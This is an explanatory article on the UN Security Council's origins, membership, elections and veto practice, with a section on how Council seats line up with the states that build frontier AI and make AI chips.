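# The UN Security Council and threats from new technology: membership, powers and the case of artificial intelligence

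## Why was the Security Council created?

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and each can veto a draft on any non-procedural matter by voting against it. The other ten, the elected members, serve two-year terms and have no veto. No other UN body can oblige every member state to impose sanctions, or authorise states to use force. Most of the Council's business since its first meeting in January 1946 has concerned wars, but over the past decade its members have also met to discuss cyberattacks, drones and artificial intelligence (AI).

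The Council's powers come from the UN's founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, which delegates signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. An earlier organisation, the League of Nations, had failed to keep the peace after the First World War, and much of the Charter was written to fix what had gone wrong with the League.

### What the League's Council lacked

The League began work in January 1920. Like the UN, it had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council on which the great powers had permanent seats. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated treaty text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, shows the League's weak points. Except on procedure and in a few listed cases, a decision in either body needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. If one state attacked another, the Council could "advise" on a response and "recommend"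 what forces each government should contribute, but governments did not have to follow the advice.

The League of Nations' members had also promised to cut off all trade with an aggressor immediately. But no body could make a binding decision that this promise applied, so each government judged for itself. In 1921 the League's Assembly proposed an amendment under which the League's Council would give an "opinion" on whether a state had broken the treaty. Too few states ratified even this modest change for it to take effect.

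The League's Council met in sessions rather than continuously. It had to meet at least once a year, and it held 107 sessions between January 1920 and December 1939, or roughly five a year.

The League of Nations' two best-known failures suggest that it collapsed more because it had no power to compel states than because its decisions required unanimity, the cause that short histories tend to give. After Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, the League's Assembly took seventeen months to find against it. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute, and then gave notice that it would leave. In October 1935 the members of the League's Council found that Italy had broken the League's founding treaty by invading Ethiopia, and sanctions followed. Italy occupied Ethiopia anyway, and the sanctions ended in July 1936.

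The League of Nations also lacked several great powers. The United States never joined. Germany and Japan gave notice in 1933 that they would leave, and Italy did the same in 1937. The Soviet Union joined only in 1934 and was expelled in December 1939, which left Britain and France as the only permanent members of the League's Council.

### The bargain of 1945

Allied governments started planning a successor to the League of Nations while the Second World War was still going badly for them. In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill referred in passing to a future "wider and permanent system of general security". At Moscow in October 1943, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China committed themselves to creating a new organisation, and each then had its experts draft a plan. The United Nations legal library dates the first joint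 draft to the talks held at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. The Americans and British met the Soviet delegation first and the Chinese delegation afterwards.

At Dumbarton Oaks, the four governments agreed on most of the Council's structure. It would have eleven members, five of them permanent and six elected for two years (the number of elected members rose to ten in 1965). Member states would place armed forces at its disposal. According to the UN's own history of the period, states generally saw the League's lack of such forces as its "fatal weakness". The four governments could not agree on how the Council would vote, so they left that open.

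Roosevelt, Churchill and Joseph Stalin settled how the Council would vote at Yalta in February 1945. It would decide by majority, but on non-procedural matters the majority had to include all the permanent members. Fifty states then met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June to turn the plan into a treaty, every part of which needed a two-thirds majority.

The veto caused the longest fight, partly because nobody outside the great powers knew quite what it covered and the great powers did not agree among themselves. Forde and Evatt, two leaders of the Australian delegation, reported home in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) that New Zealand had asked the four sponsoring governments on 17 May to explain exactly which decisions a veto could block. Only the British replied, and their delegate gave a personal opinion. On 1 June, according to a cable Forde and Evatt sent three days later,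 the Soviet ambassador told the other great powers that, in Moscow's view, a veto could stop the Council from even discussing a dispute.

The American Secretary of State was taken aback. In a message published by the Office of the Historian as *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, he recalled telling the Yalta conference on 6 February that every country must be able to get a fair hearing, and that the Soviet side had accepted this the next day. The Soviet Union gave way, and US delegation minutes, also published by the Office of the Historian, record its acceptance that a procedural vote would be enough to open a discussion. That concession still matters because a permanent member can veto a resolution but cannot use its veto to stop the Council from discussing a subject.

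The great powers did not compromise on the veto. In rough terms, they offered a bargain in which the five would bear the main burden of enforcement and all other states would agree in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. In return, no majority could commit one of the five to a war or an embargo that it opposed, or use the Council's powers against it.

The smaller states saw at once that the Council could do nothing if one of the five permanent members was itself the threat. The great powers replied that responsibility for keeping the peace would fall most heavily on them. That was a fair answer to the complaint that the veto was unequal, but it did not address the complaint that the veto would leave the Council helpless. Their joint statement on voting, which the Official News Service's *Voting Procedure* carried from San Francisco in June 1945, also argued that the veto was not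 a new right, since the permanent members of the League's Council had always had one. According to minutes held by the Office of the Historian, the drafters added this argument at China's request.

Under the League of Nations' unanimity rule, every member of its Council could block a decision. The Charter limited that power to the five permanent members of the Security Council, but their veto can block binding orders, which matters much more than blocking advice. They can also veto sanctions against themselves, whereas in the League's procedure for disputes a party's own vote did not count, so Japan could not stop the finding of 1933.

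Still, there was probably no workable alternative to the veto. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have joined a Council that could vote for war against it, and other countries would have had to fight any such war. The absence of great powers had already weakened the League of Nations. The Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it, so the smaller states had little bargaining power and accepted the veto in order to have an organisation at all. Delegates adopted the Charter unanimously on 25 June 1945 and signed it the next day, and it entered into force on 24 October.

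### Articles 1 and 24 in plain words

Article 1 of the Charter lists the UN's purposes, starting with peace. The UN is to maintain peace through collective action by states to prevent and remove threats and to suppress aggression, and through peaceful settlement of disputes "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law". In the English text, that legal condition applies to settling disputes but not to collective action, and prevention has the same status as response. The other purposes are friendly relations between nations, cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems, and serving as a meeting point for these efforts.

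Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security to get "prompt and effective action", and they agree that the Council "acts on their behalf". When its fifteen members take a decision, they therefore legally act for the other 178 as well, and under Article 25 those states have promised to carry it out. The Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles, and it reports to the wider membership every year.

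The Security Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" rather than exclusive, so other UN bodies may also discuss threats to peace. But the League of Nations had given its Assembly and Council the same remit in the same words, and the Charter's drafters wanted one body clearly in charge. They also required each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so that the Council could meet at short notice.

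### A wartime design

The Security Council predates the Cold War, although people often call it a Cold War-era institution. The UN Charter, which created it, was signed in San Francisco almost three weeks before the first atomic test on 16 July 1945. Almost nobody who worked on the Charter knew about the bomb, and the word "atomic" does not appear in the text. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council's work, makes a milder version of the same mistake when it places the UN's creation "at the dawn of the atomic age". That is right for October 1945, when the Charter took effect, but its text had been final for four months. The UN's own negotiations on controlling atomic energy began only in 1946.

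The Charter's drafters had the war against Germany and Japan in mind. The permanent members are the leading powers of the winning side, and the Charter still contains clauses on "enemy" states, meaning states that had fought any of its signatories in the Second World War. The plan assumed that the wartime alliance would hold, but it did not, and the Cold War shaped how the Council worked in practice.

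The clearest failure of the original plan is that the Council never received the forces promised at Dumbarton Oaks. Under Article 43, every member state undertook to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available to the Council "on its call". The Council was to negotiate special agreements "as soon as possible" to set the number and types of forces, their readiness and their general location. Members would also keep air force units ready for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff would help to plan and direct operations.

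Lending national contingents to the Council was a compromise that fell short of a bolder idea, a truly international air force. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, draws on a history by Waqar Zaidi to describe the interwar enthusiasm for such a force. *The Economist* took the idea seriously in 1933, American international lawyers debated it in detail in 1944, and the Soviet delegation raised it at Dumbarton Oaks.

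Even the compromise failed because, as Chesterman notes, states have never concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Military Staff Committee reported in 1948 that it could not complete its task, and it has met ever since without a formal agenda item. As a stopgap, the Charter provided for the five permanent members to consult on joint action until the agreements came into force. Read literally, that provision still applies, since none ever did.

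No state has ever committed forces to the Security Council in the way the Charter provided for, although some of the five permanent members have led operations with the Council's approval. The Council therefore has no standing army, and when it wants to use force it has to authorise willing states to supply it. This also leaves the bargain of 1945 lopsided, because the five permanent members got their veto in return for taking on enforcement.

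### Bodies, texts and meetings

The Council's work constantly involves two other parts of the UN, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General. Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, which elects ten of the Council's members. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but its resolutions on peace and security are recommendations. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, the UN's chief administrator, on the Council's recommendation. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security.

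The Council's strongest text is a resolution, which it adopts by vote. A resolution binds states where it contains a decision. A presidential statement, which the president issues on behalf of the Council, is weaker. All fifteen members have to agree to its wording, so a single elected member can hold it up.

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, in the English alphabetical order of their names. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* lists the president's formal powers, such as calling and chairing meetings and approving the provisional agenda. The president can also usually add events on subjects it cares about, which is more valuable in practice. Technology has no standing place on the agenda, so it has often reached the Council this way.

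How much a meeting can achieve depends on its format. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024) sets out the formal types; the last two types in the table are informal.

| Format | Who takes part | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Council members, and other UN members that ask to speak | Yes |
| Debate | Council members, and states with a direct or special interest | Yes |
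| Briefing | Officials or experts report, and Council members may respond | Yes |
| Private meeting | Council members and invited participants | No |
| Arria-formula meeting | Council members and guests, often outside experts | Varies |
| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and invited states or officials | No |

Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more Council members call the meeting, attendance is voluntary, and members adopt no decisions there. This makes it an easy way to raise a subject that some members would rather avoid. Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings specifically on technology from late 2016 to 2025, and nearly two thirds of them were Arria-formula meetings.

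## Who sits on the Council and how are the seats filled?

Article 23 of the Charter names the permanent members. The text that the United Nations publishes today still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, although a different government took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

### How the elections work

The General Assembly fills five of the ten elected seats each year, and the winners join the Council on 1 January. To win, a state needs two thirds of the votes cast, which Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) puts at 129 if all 193 UN members vote. The ballot is secret and abstentions do not count. An unopposed candidate still has to reach the threshold, though none has ever failed to.

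If no candidate wins two thirds of the vote in a contested race, the Assembly keeps voting. Up to three rounds are limited to the leading candidates, then up to three allow new candidates as well, and the cycle repeats until someone wins. In 1979, Colombia and Cuba were deadlocked for more than 150 rounds over ten weeks before Mexico took the seat as a compromise.

An elected member cannot stand for immediate re-election when its term ends. It can return later, and some states do so often. Japan has served 24 years in total and Brazil 22.

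Under Article 23, the Assembly must pay regard first to a candidate's contribution to peace and to the UN's other purposes, and "also to equitable geographical distribution". In practice geography comes first, because a 1963 resolution divides the seats among regions. The table combines group sizes from Security Council Report with the results of the latest election, held on 3 June 2026, from *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (Mishra, 2026).

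| Regional group | States in group | Elected seats | Members at the end of 2026 | Members from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Somalia | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Zimbabwe |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 2 | Bahrain, Pakistan | Bahrain, Kyrgyzstan |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | Latvia | Latvia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | Colombia, Panama | Colombia, Trinidad and Tobago |
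| Western Europe and others | 28 | 2 | Denmark, Greece | Austria, Portugal |

The Western group has one elected seat for every 14 members, and the Asia-Pacific group has one for every 27. The Western group also includes two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom, and the United States attends its meetings as an observer. *UNSC Reform*, from the Ottawa research centre CIPS, reasonably concludes that the West has too many seats for its numbers, and Africa and Asia too few.

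In practice, the Assembly has more choice for some regions' seats than for others. African states mostly take turns, and Latin American and Caribbean states have tried to avoid contests since 2006, when Guatemala and Venezuela deadlocked for 47 rounds of voting. Africa and Asia also alternate in putting forward an Arab candidate under an unwritten understanding, and an Arab state has sat on the Council continuously since 1968. The Western group has no rotation, and its members regularly compete for seats.

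In the June 2026 election, Portugal won a seat with 134 votes and Austria with 131. Germany, which had already served six times, lost with 104. Kyrgyzstan beat the Philippines by 142 votes to 49 in the fourth round and will join the Council for the first time. Zimbabwe and Trinidad and Tobago had no declared rivals.

### How two permanent seats changed hands

The Republic of China was one of the Council's founding members. After its government lost the civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, it kept China's seat at the UN for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly decided, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions, that the People's Republic in Beijing was the only lawful representative of China. *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971) gave the Council the text of the decision, which also expelled "the representatives of Chiang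 Kai-Shek", the leader in Taiwan.

To expel a member state under Article 6, the Assembly would have needed a recommendation from the Security Council, where the United States or the Republic of China itself could have used a veto. China Books Review's *The inevitable vote* explains that the Assembly avoided this by treating its decision as a question of who represented China, which remained a member throughout.

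The Soviet seat passed to Russia with even less formality. In December 1991, eleven Soviet republics agreed to dissolve the union and to support Russia in keeping the Soviet place at the UN, including the permanent seat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, informed the Secretary-General of this by letter on 24 December. The UN's member-state entry *Russian Federation* describes Russia as continuing the Soviet membership, which meant that Russia did not have to apply as a new state.

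No vote followed. The American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands* recounts that the UN accepted the change without meaningful debate, and that the Council's Western members were relieved by the republics' agreement. Those members had good reason to want the matter settled quickly, since an argument over who deserved the Soviet seat could easily have spread to the British and French seats.

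### The enlargement of 1963 to 1965

The Council has grown only once. It started with six elected seats, which the permanent members informally shared out in 1946: two for Latin America, and one each for the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Western Europe and the British Commonwealth. Diplomats called this the gentlemen's agreement. The United States thought it covered only the first election, while the Soviet Union thought it was meant to last. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, cites an American official, Harlan Cleveland, who told senators that the parties had been arguing about the agreement ever since.

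Decolonisation made the 1946 agreement on seats untenable. Between 1945 and 1965 the UN grew from 51 members to 117, and the share from Asia, Africa and the Caribbean rose from a quarter to about half. The new states had to compete for seats that the agreement had assigned to others. In 1955 the Philippines ran for the Eastern European seat, and after 36 rounds of voting it and Yugoslavia agreed to serve one year each. Four more contests ended in split terms over the next eight years.

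In 1963 African and Asian states proposed amending the Charter to add four elected seats. The resolution, printed in full in the UK Foreign Office's *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1966), calls the existing Council "inequitable and unbalanced". It gave African and Asian states five of the ten elected seats, which the two groups agreed to split three to two.

The Soviet Union and France both sought a delay. According to the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), the Soviet delegate argued that nobody could lawfully amend the Charter without the consent of Beijing, which was not then in the UN. Ethiopia's delegate answered that African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted a vote that day, 17 December 1963, the last day of the session.

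They won the vote by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions. Of the permanent members, only the Republic of China voted in favour. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained (Johnson, 1965, *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter*).

A permanent member has no veto in the General Assembly, so those votes could not stop the resolution. But under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment takes effect only when two thirds of UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members. Any of the five could therefore have blocked the enlargement by not ratifying the amendment. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, the Soviet Union ratified it in February 1965, the United Kingdom in June, and the other three in August. The amendment entered into force on 31 August,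 when the United States became the last of the five to ratify it, one day before the Assembly's deadline. The larger Council began work on 1 January 1966.

Governments that had refused to vote for the enlargement went on to ratify it partly because they lost little by it. It left the permanent seats and the veto alone, as Johnson told the Senate. The majority needed for a decision rose from seven votes out of eleven to nine out of fifteen, a slightly smaller share (60 per cent instead of 64). Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, assured senators that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto than before. Schwelb thought this optimistic because it assumed that the United States, Britain and France would vote together, and the Americans and French had differed over the Dominican Republic only that spring.

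France also had its own reason. Its government thought that the General Assembly had taken on too much, and that a Council with more African and Asian members would regain prestige from the Assembly. The Soviet change of mind is harder to explain, and the American Secretary of State told senators that Moscow had given no reason for it. But Soviet diplomats had spent years courting the newly independent states, and being the only government to keep them off the Council would have undermined that effort.

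A second attempt to enlarge the Council failed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, even though the Cold War and decolonisation were still shaping UN politics, so great-power interests do not fully explain why the 1963 enlargement succeeded. *The curious case of the United Nations security council expansion of 1963* (2025), a seminar notice from the European University Institute in Florence, summarises Giovanni Mantilla's research on both attempts in the archives of six states. Mantilla found that the African and Asian coalition held together and negotiated skilfully in the 1960s, but that from 1979 to 1981 it was the reluctant great powers that did so. Procedural tactics and luck also mattered. Later proposals for new seats have all stalled.

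### What elected members can do

Elected members have most of the powers of permanent members, apart from the veto. Each holds the presidency at least once during its term, and at other times it can ask the president to call a meeting. Elected members prompted several of the Council's meetings on AI.

They can also draft resolutions. Most subjects on the agenda have one or two "penholders", members who write the first draft and run the negotiations. France, the United Kingdom and the United States usually do this, but elected members have taken on more of it over the past decade. In 2026, according to Security Council Report, Denmark was the penholder on humanitarian aid to Syria, Panama shared the role with the United States on Haiti, and Greece shared it with the United States on the Red Sea.

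Elected members can also chair the committees that oversee sanctions. A chair runs the meetings, reports to the Council and handles requests to add or remove names from a sanctions list. All fifteen Council members must agree on who chairs each committee, and in early June 2026 they had still not agreed on the chairs for that year.

Elected members' greatest power is to withhold their votes. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members support a draft, they need four more. Before the enlargement they needed only two. Seven elected members can therefore defeat any draft by voting against it or abstaining. On procedural questions, where the veto does not apply, nine of the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members and put a subject up for discussion.

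Getting seven of the ten elected members to act together is hard, because they come from five regions and many depend on a permanent member for aid or protection. The three African members, which often coordinate their positions, come closest to a standing bloc, and Guyana joined them during its term in 2024 and 2025. But every elected member leaves after two years, often just as its diplomats have learned the work, while the permanent members keep gaining experience.

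### Where frontier AI is built

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, remarked after a Council debate on AI in September 2025 that the permanent membership "still reflects the geopolitical realities of 1945". That is generally true, but less so for frontier AI (the most capable AI systems available at a given time), because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have permanent seats. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. France has a smaller developer, Mistral, and Russia has none near the frontier.

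The match is much worse for the industries that frontier AI depends on. Several states that play a large part in making chips or running data centres have no permanent seat. None of the states listed below was on the Council at the end of 2026 or will be on it in 2027.

| State | Part in the AI industry | Most recent term on the Council |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory chips for AI processors | 2024–2025 |
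| Japan | Materials and equipment for making chips | 2023–2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres | 2022–2023 |
| India | Software engineering and data centres | 2021–2022 |
| Germany | Optics for chipmaking machines, and data centres | 2019–2020 |
| Netherlands | Machines that print the most advanced chips | 2018 |

Germany lost its bid for a seat in June 2026 and cannot join the Council before 2029. India is seeking a seat for 2028 and 2029. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, cannot stand for election because its government has had no place in the UN since the 1971 vote. If the Council ordered controls on AI chips, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to carry them out under Article 25, quite possibly without having had a vote.

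None of the ten elected members in 2027 is home to a leading AI developer or to a maker of the most advanced chips. They approach AI mostly as countries that will use systems built elsewhere. At the debate in September 2025, Guyana and Somalia, both elected members at the time, warned of "digital colonialism". Trinidad and Tobago made AI one of three priorities in its campaign for a seat, and argued that small island states should help write the rules. If the United States and China agreed on a text about AI and the other three permanent members supported it, they would still need votes from at least four of these ten states.

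## How does the Council vote, and what does the veto stop?

Each Council member has one vote. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on a procedural matter, such as whether to hold a meeting or whom to invite, needs nine votes in favour, and no member can veto it. On any other matter, a draft needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* quotes the article. In practice, the draft passes if it has nine votes in favour and no permanent member votes against it.

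A draft that gets fewer than nine votes in favour fails however the permanent members vote, so a permanent member's "no" does not count as a veto in that case. A UK government (2015) list of vetoed drafts follows this convention. The tallies below are invented examples, showing votes for, against and abstaining.

| Tally | Who votes against | Procedural matter | Any other matter |
|---|---|---|---|
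| 14–1–0 | A permanent member | Passes | Fails because of the veto |
| 14–1–0 | An elected member | Passes | Passes |
| 9–0–6 | Nobody | Passes | Passes, even if all five permanent members abstain |
| 8–0–7 | Nobody | Fails | Fails, one vote short |
| 9–6–0 | All five permanent members and one elected member | Passes | Fails, with five vetoes |
| 8–2–5 | One permanent and one elected member | Fails | Fails, one vote short, with no veto |

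In June 2025 the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, which the ten elected members had jointly proposed. UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) gives the vote as 14 to 1. In November 1990 Cuba and Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but the resolution passed with 12 votes because Cuba and Yemen, as elected members, had no veto and China abstained.

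In December 2014, a draft resolution on Palestinian statehood received eight votes in favour, two against (the United States and Australia) and five abstentions. The United States would have vetoed it, but did not have to because the draft fell one vote short of the nine it needed. A permanent member that can persuade enough others to abstain can block a draft without the bad publicity of a veto.

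### Abstention and absence

A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote in favour. The Council dropped the literal reading almost at once. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain, insisting that he was setting no precedent. The Council treated the resolution as adopted, and other permanent members soon abstained too.

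In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not block a resolution. The Council had asked it for an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument. It found that Council presidents and members had consistently treated such abstentions as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, that UN members generally accepted this, and that a permanent member wanting to stop a resolution had only to vote against it. The Court relied more on 25 years of practice than on the wording of Article 27, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

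Permanent members abstain to let through resolutions they dislike but do not want to block. Russia and China did so in November 2025, when the Council endorsed an American plan for Gaza. In January 2020 a resolution on aid to Syria passed although France was the only permanent member to vote for it. In December 1973 a resolution on a Middle East peace conference passed on the votes of the ten elected members alone, with four permanent members abstaining and China taking no part.

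Absence is a harder case. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out in protest at the Republic of China's hold on the Chinese seat, and he was still away when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The Council, which then had eleven members and needed seven votes, passed three resolutions without him:

| Date in 1950 | What the Council did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Called on North Korea to withdraw | 9–0, Yugoslavia abstaining |
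| 27 June | Recommended that states help South Korea repel the attack | 7–1, Yugoslavia against, Egypt and India not voting |
| 7 July | Recommended a joint force under American command | 7–0, Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining |

The Soviet Union called all three illegal, arguing that they lacked its concurring vote and that the Republic of China's vote was invalid. Without that vote, the last two resolutions would have had only six votes and failed. The majority treated absence like abstention. The 1971 opinion does not quite settle whether that was right, since it deals with members who choose to abstain, but the question has rarely mattered since. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August 1950 to take up the presidency, and no permanent member has tried a long boycott again.

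### Who decides what is procedural?

The Charter does not define which matters are procedural. In their joint statement at San Francisco, the great powers said that if members disagreed about whether something was procedural, the vote on that question would be open to veto. A permanent member could therefore use its veto twice, first to stop the Council from treating a draft as procedural and then to defeat the draft. Diplomats call this the double veto. The Soviet Union used it in 1948 to stop the Council from setting up a subcommittee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

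Council presidents then found a way to stop the double veto. In September 1950 the Republic of China tried to block an invitation to Beijing's representatives by insisting that the matter was not procedural. The British president ruled that it was procedural, and under the Council's rules a president's ruling stands unless enough members vote to overturn it. An Italian president did the same in 1959, when the Soviet Union opposed a subcommittee on Laos. No double veto has succeeded since the 1940s.

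Objections to a meeting now tend to fail quickly. In January 2022, Russia and China voted against discussing the Russian troops near Ukraine's border, and lost by 10 votes to 2. In September 2026, Russia objected to discussing Iran under the heading of "non-proliferation". According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia said the item was no longer on the Council's agenda. The meeting went ahead, so Russia had to veto the draft resolution instead.

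### The duty to abstain

Under the final clause of Article 27, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and in one type of decision on regional settlement under Article 52. The rule applies to permanent members too, so on paper they cannot veto a Chapter VI text about their own dispute, but members now mostly ignore it. Argentina gave one of the last clear examples of compliance in 1960, when it did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

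A member can easily avoid the duty to abstain in two ways. The duty does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, and many draft resolutions do not state which chapter they are based on. A member can also argue that the subject is a "situation" and not a "dispute". South Africa also raised the duty in the Namibia case, and the Court answered that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a situation.

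On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun the day before. Norway's ambassador said that, in the spirit of the Charter, Russia should have abstained. But the other permanent members would find it hard to insist on this, because they would then have to abstain in their own disputes. In October 1986, for example, the United States vetoed a draft calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had just won against it in the International Court of Justice.

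### The votes on nuclear weapons in space

In April and May 2024 the Council voted on rival texts about weapons in space, and each failed for a different reason. American officials believed that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear device and could destroy other satellites. According to SpaceNews, the United States and Japan drafted the first text in response to reports about this satellite.

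Russia is a party to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which already prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit. The draft resolution it vetoed in 2024 mostly restated this ban. The draft went beyond the treaty only in asking states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council draft resolution on a weapon-free outer space* (2024) quotes the draft's call for all states, "in particular those with major space capabilities", to help prevent an arms race in space. More than 60 states co-sponsored the draft.

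Before the vote on 24 April, Russia proposed an amendment to extend the draft from weapons of mass destruction to every kind of weapon in space. Outlook India reports that the amendment got seven votes, two short of the nine it needed, with seven against and one abstention. The Council then voted on the main draft, which got 13 votes in favour. China abstained, and Russia's veto defeated the draft.

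Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, called the draft "absurd and politicised". Russia mainly objected that singling out weapons of mass destruction would leave states free to put other weapons in orbit. The American ambassador asked why a country that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them.

Russia returned on 20 May with its own draft, which called for a ban on all weapons in space. It also got seven votes for and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*). China, Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone voted with Russia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, but their votes did not count as vetoes because the draft was two votes short of the nine it needed to pass.

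The United States called the Russian text a distraction from Russia's own veto. It also told the Council that a satellite Russia had launched four days earlier was probably an anti-satellite weapon. Western governments object more generally that such bans are very hard to define and check. For example, a satellite that can grab and repair another satellite can also break it.

Russia was right that the law has a gap, since the 1967 treaty does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit. But wanting a stronger text was hardly a reason to block one that restated an obligation Russia says it accepts. China had backed the amendment and still only abstained on the main draft. The veto's effect is also easy to exaggerate, because the American and Japanese draft had no inspections or penalties, and adopting it would have embarrassed Russia more than constrained it.

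### How often permanent members use the veto

The table uses the count in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April 2026. It also includes the two vetoes that Russia and China cast on 17 September and the one that Russia cast on 30 October, so the total is current to early December 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes | Of these, on applications to join the UN | Since 1990 | Most recent |
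|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 51 | 44 | October 2026, Western Sahara |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 | September 2025, Gaza |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | December 1989, Panama |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 | September 2026, Iran |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | December 1989, Panama |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 | |

These 323 vetoes defeated 267 proposals because two or three permanent members sometimes vetoed the same one. The Republic of China cast one of the 23 Chinese vetoes, in 1955. Some published totals are two higher because they include vetoes in private meetings on choosing the Secretary-General.

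Russia has cast the most vetoes partly because, in the UN's early years, the Soviet Union repeatedly blocked membership applicants from the Western camp in response to what it saw as an unfair Western effort to keep out Eastern European states. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, recommend leaving out membership vetoes when comparing countries, because some applicants applied several times and were vetoed each time. Without those vetoes, Russia has 107 and the United States 87.

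Which countries use the veto has depended heavily on which side has a majority. *Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) follows the legal scholar Michael Scharf in dividing the Cold War at about 1965. Before then, the General Assembly leaned towards the West and the United States never needed a veto. The United States cast its first in March 1970, after decolonisation had changed the membership. Since then it has used the veto more than any other country, most often to protect Israel. China rarely vetoes alone, and every veto it has cast since 2007 has been alongside Russia.

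The number of vetoed drafts fell to ten in the 1990s and has risen since. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. In 2024 they defeated seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. Few of the vetoed drafts concerned technology, apart from the space draft and a handful on weapons programmes, including two that would have kept experts monitoring the sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

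Counts of vetoes also leave out the drafts that sponsors abandon, so a low count can mean that members have stopped trying to pass resolutions. In May 2026 Bahrain and the United States had a final draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, apparently with 138 co-sponsors. It never came to a vote because China and Russia had raised concerns and would probably have vetoed it. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) also found that by early August nobody had put a draft on Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the Palestinian territories to a vote that year.

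### What happens after a veto

A veto stops a decision, but it does not always leave things as they were. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed to close the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara the following April and to back autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Eleven members voted in favour, according to the Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia vetoed the draft and put forward its own, which would have extended the mission for a year. The Russian draft got three votes, with the United States against and eleven members abstaining, according to Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). The mandate ran out the next day, so the Russian veto helped to end the mission six months earlier than the US draft would have.

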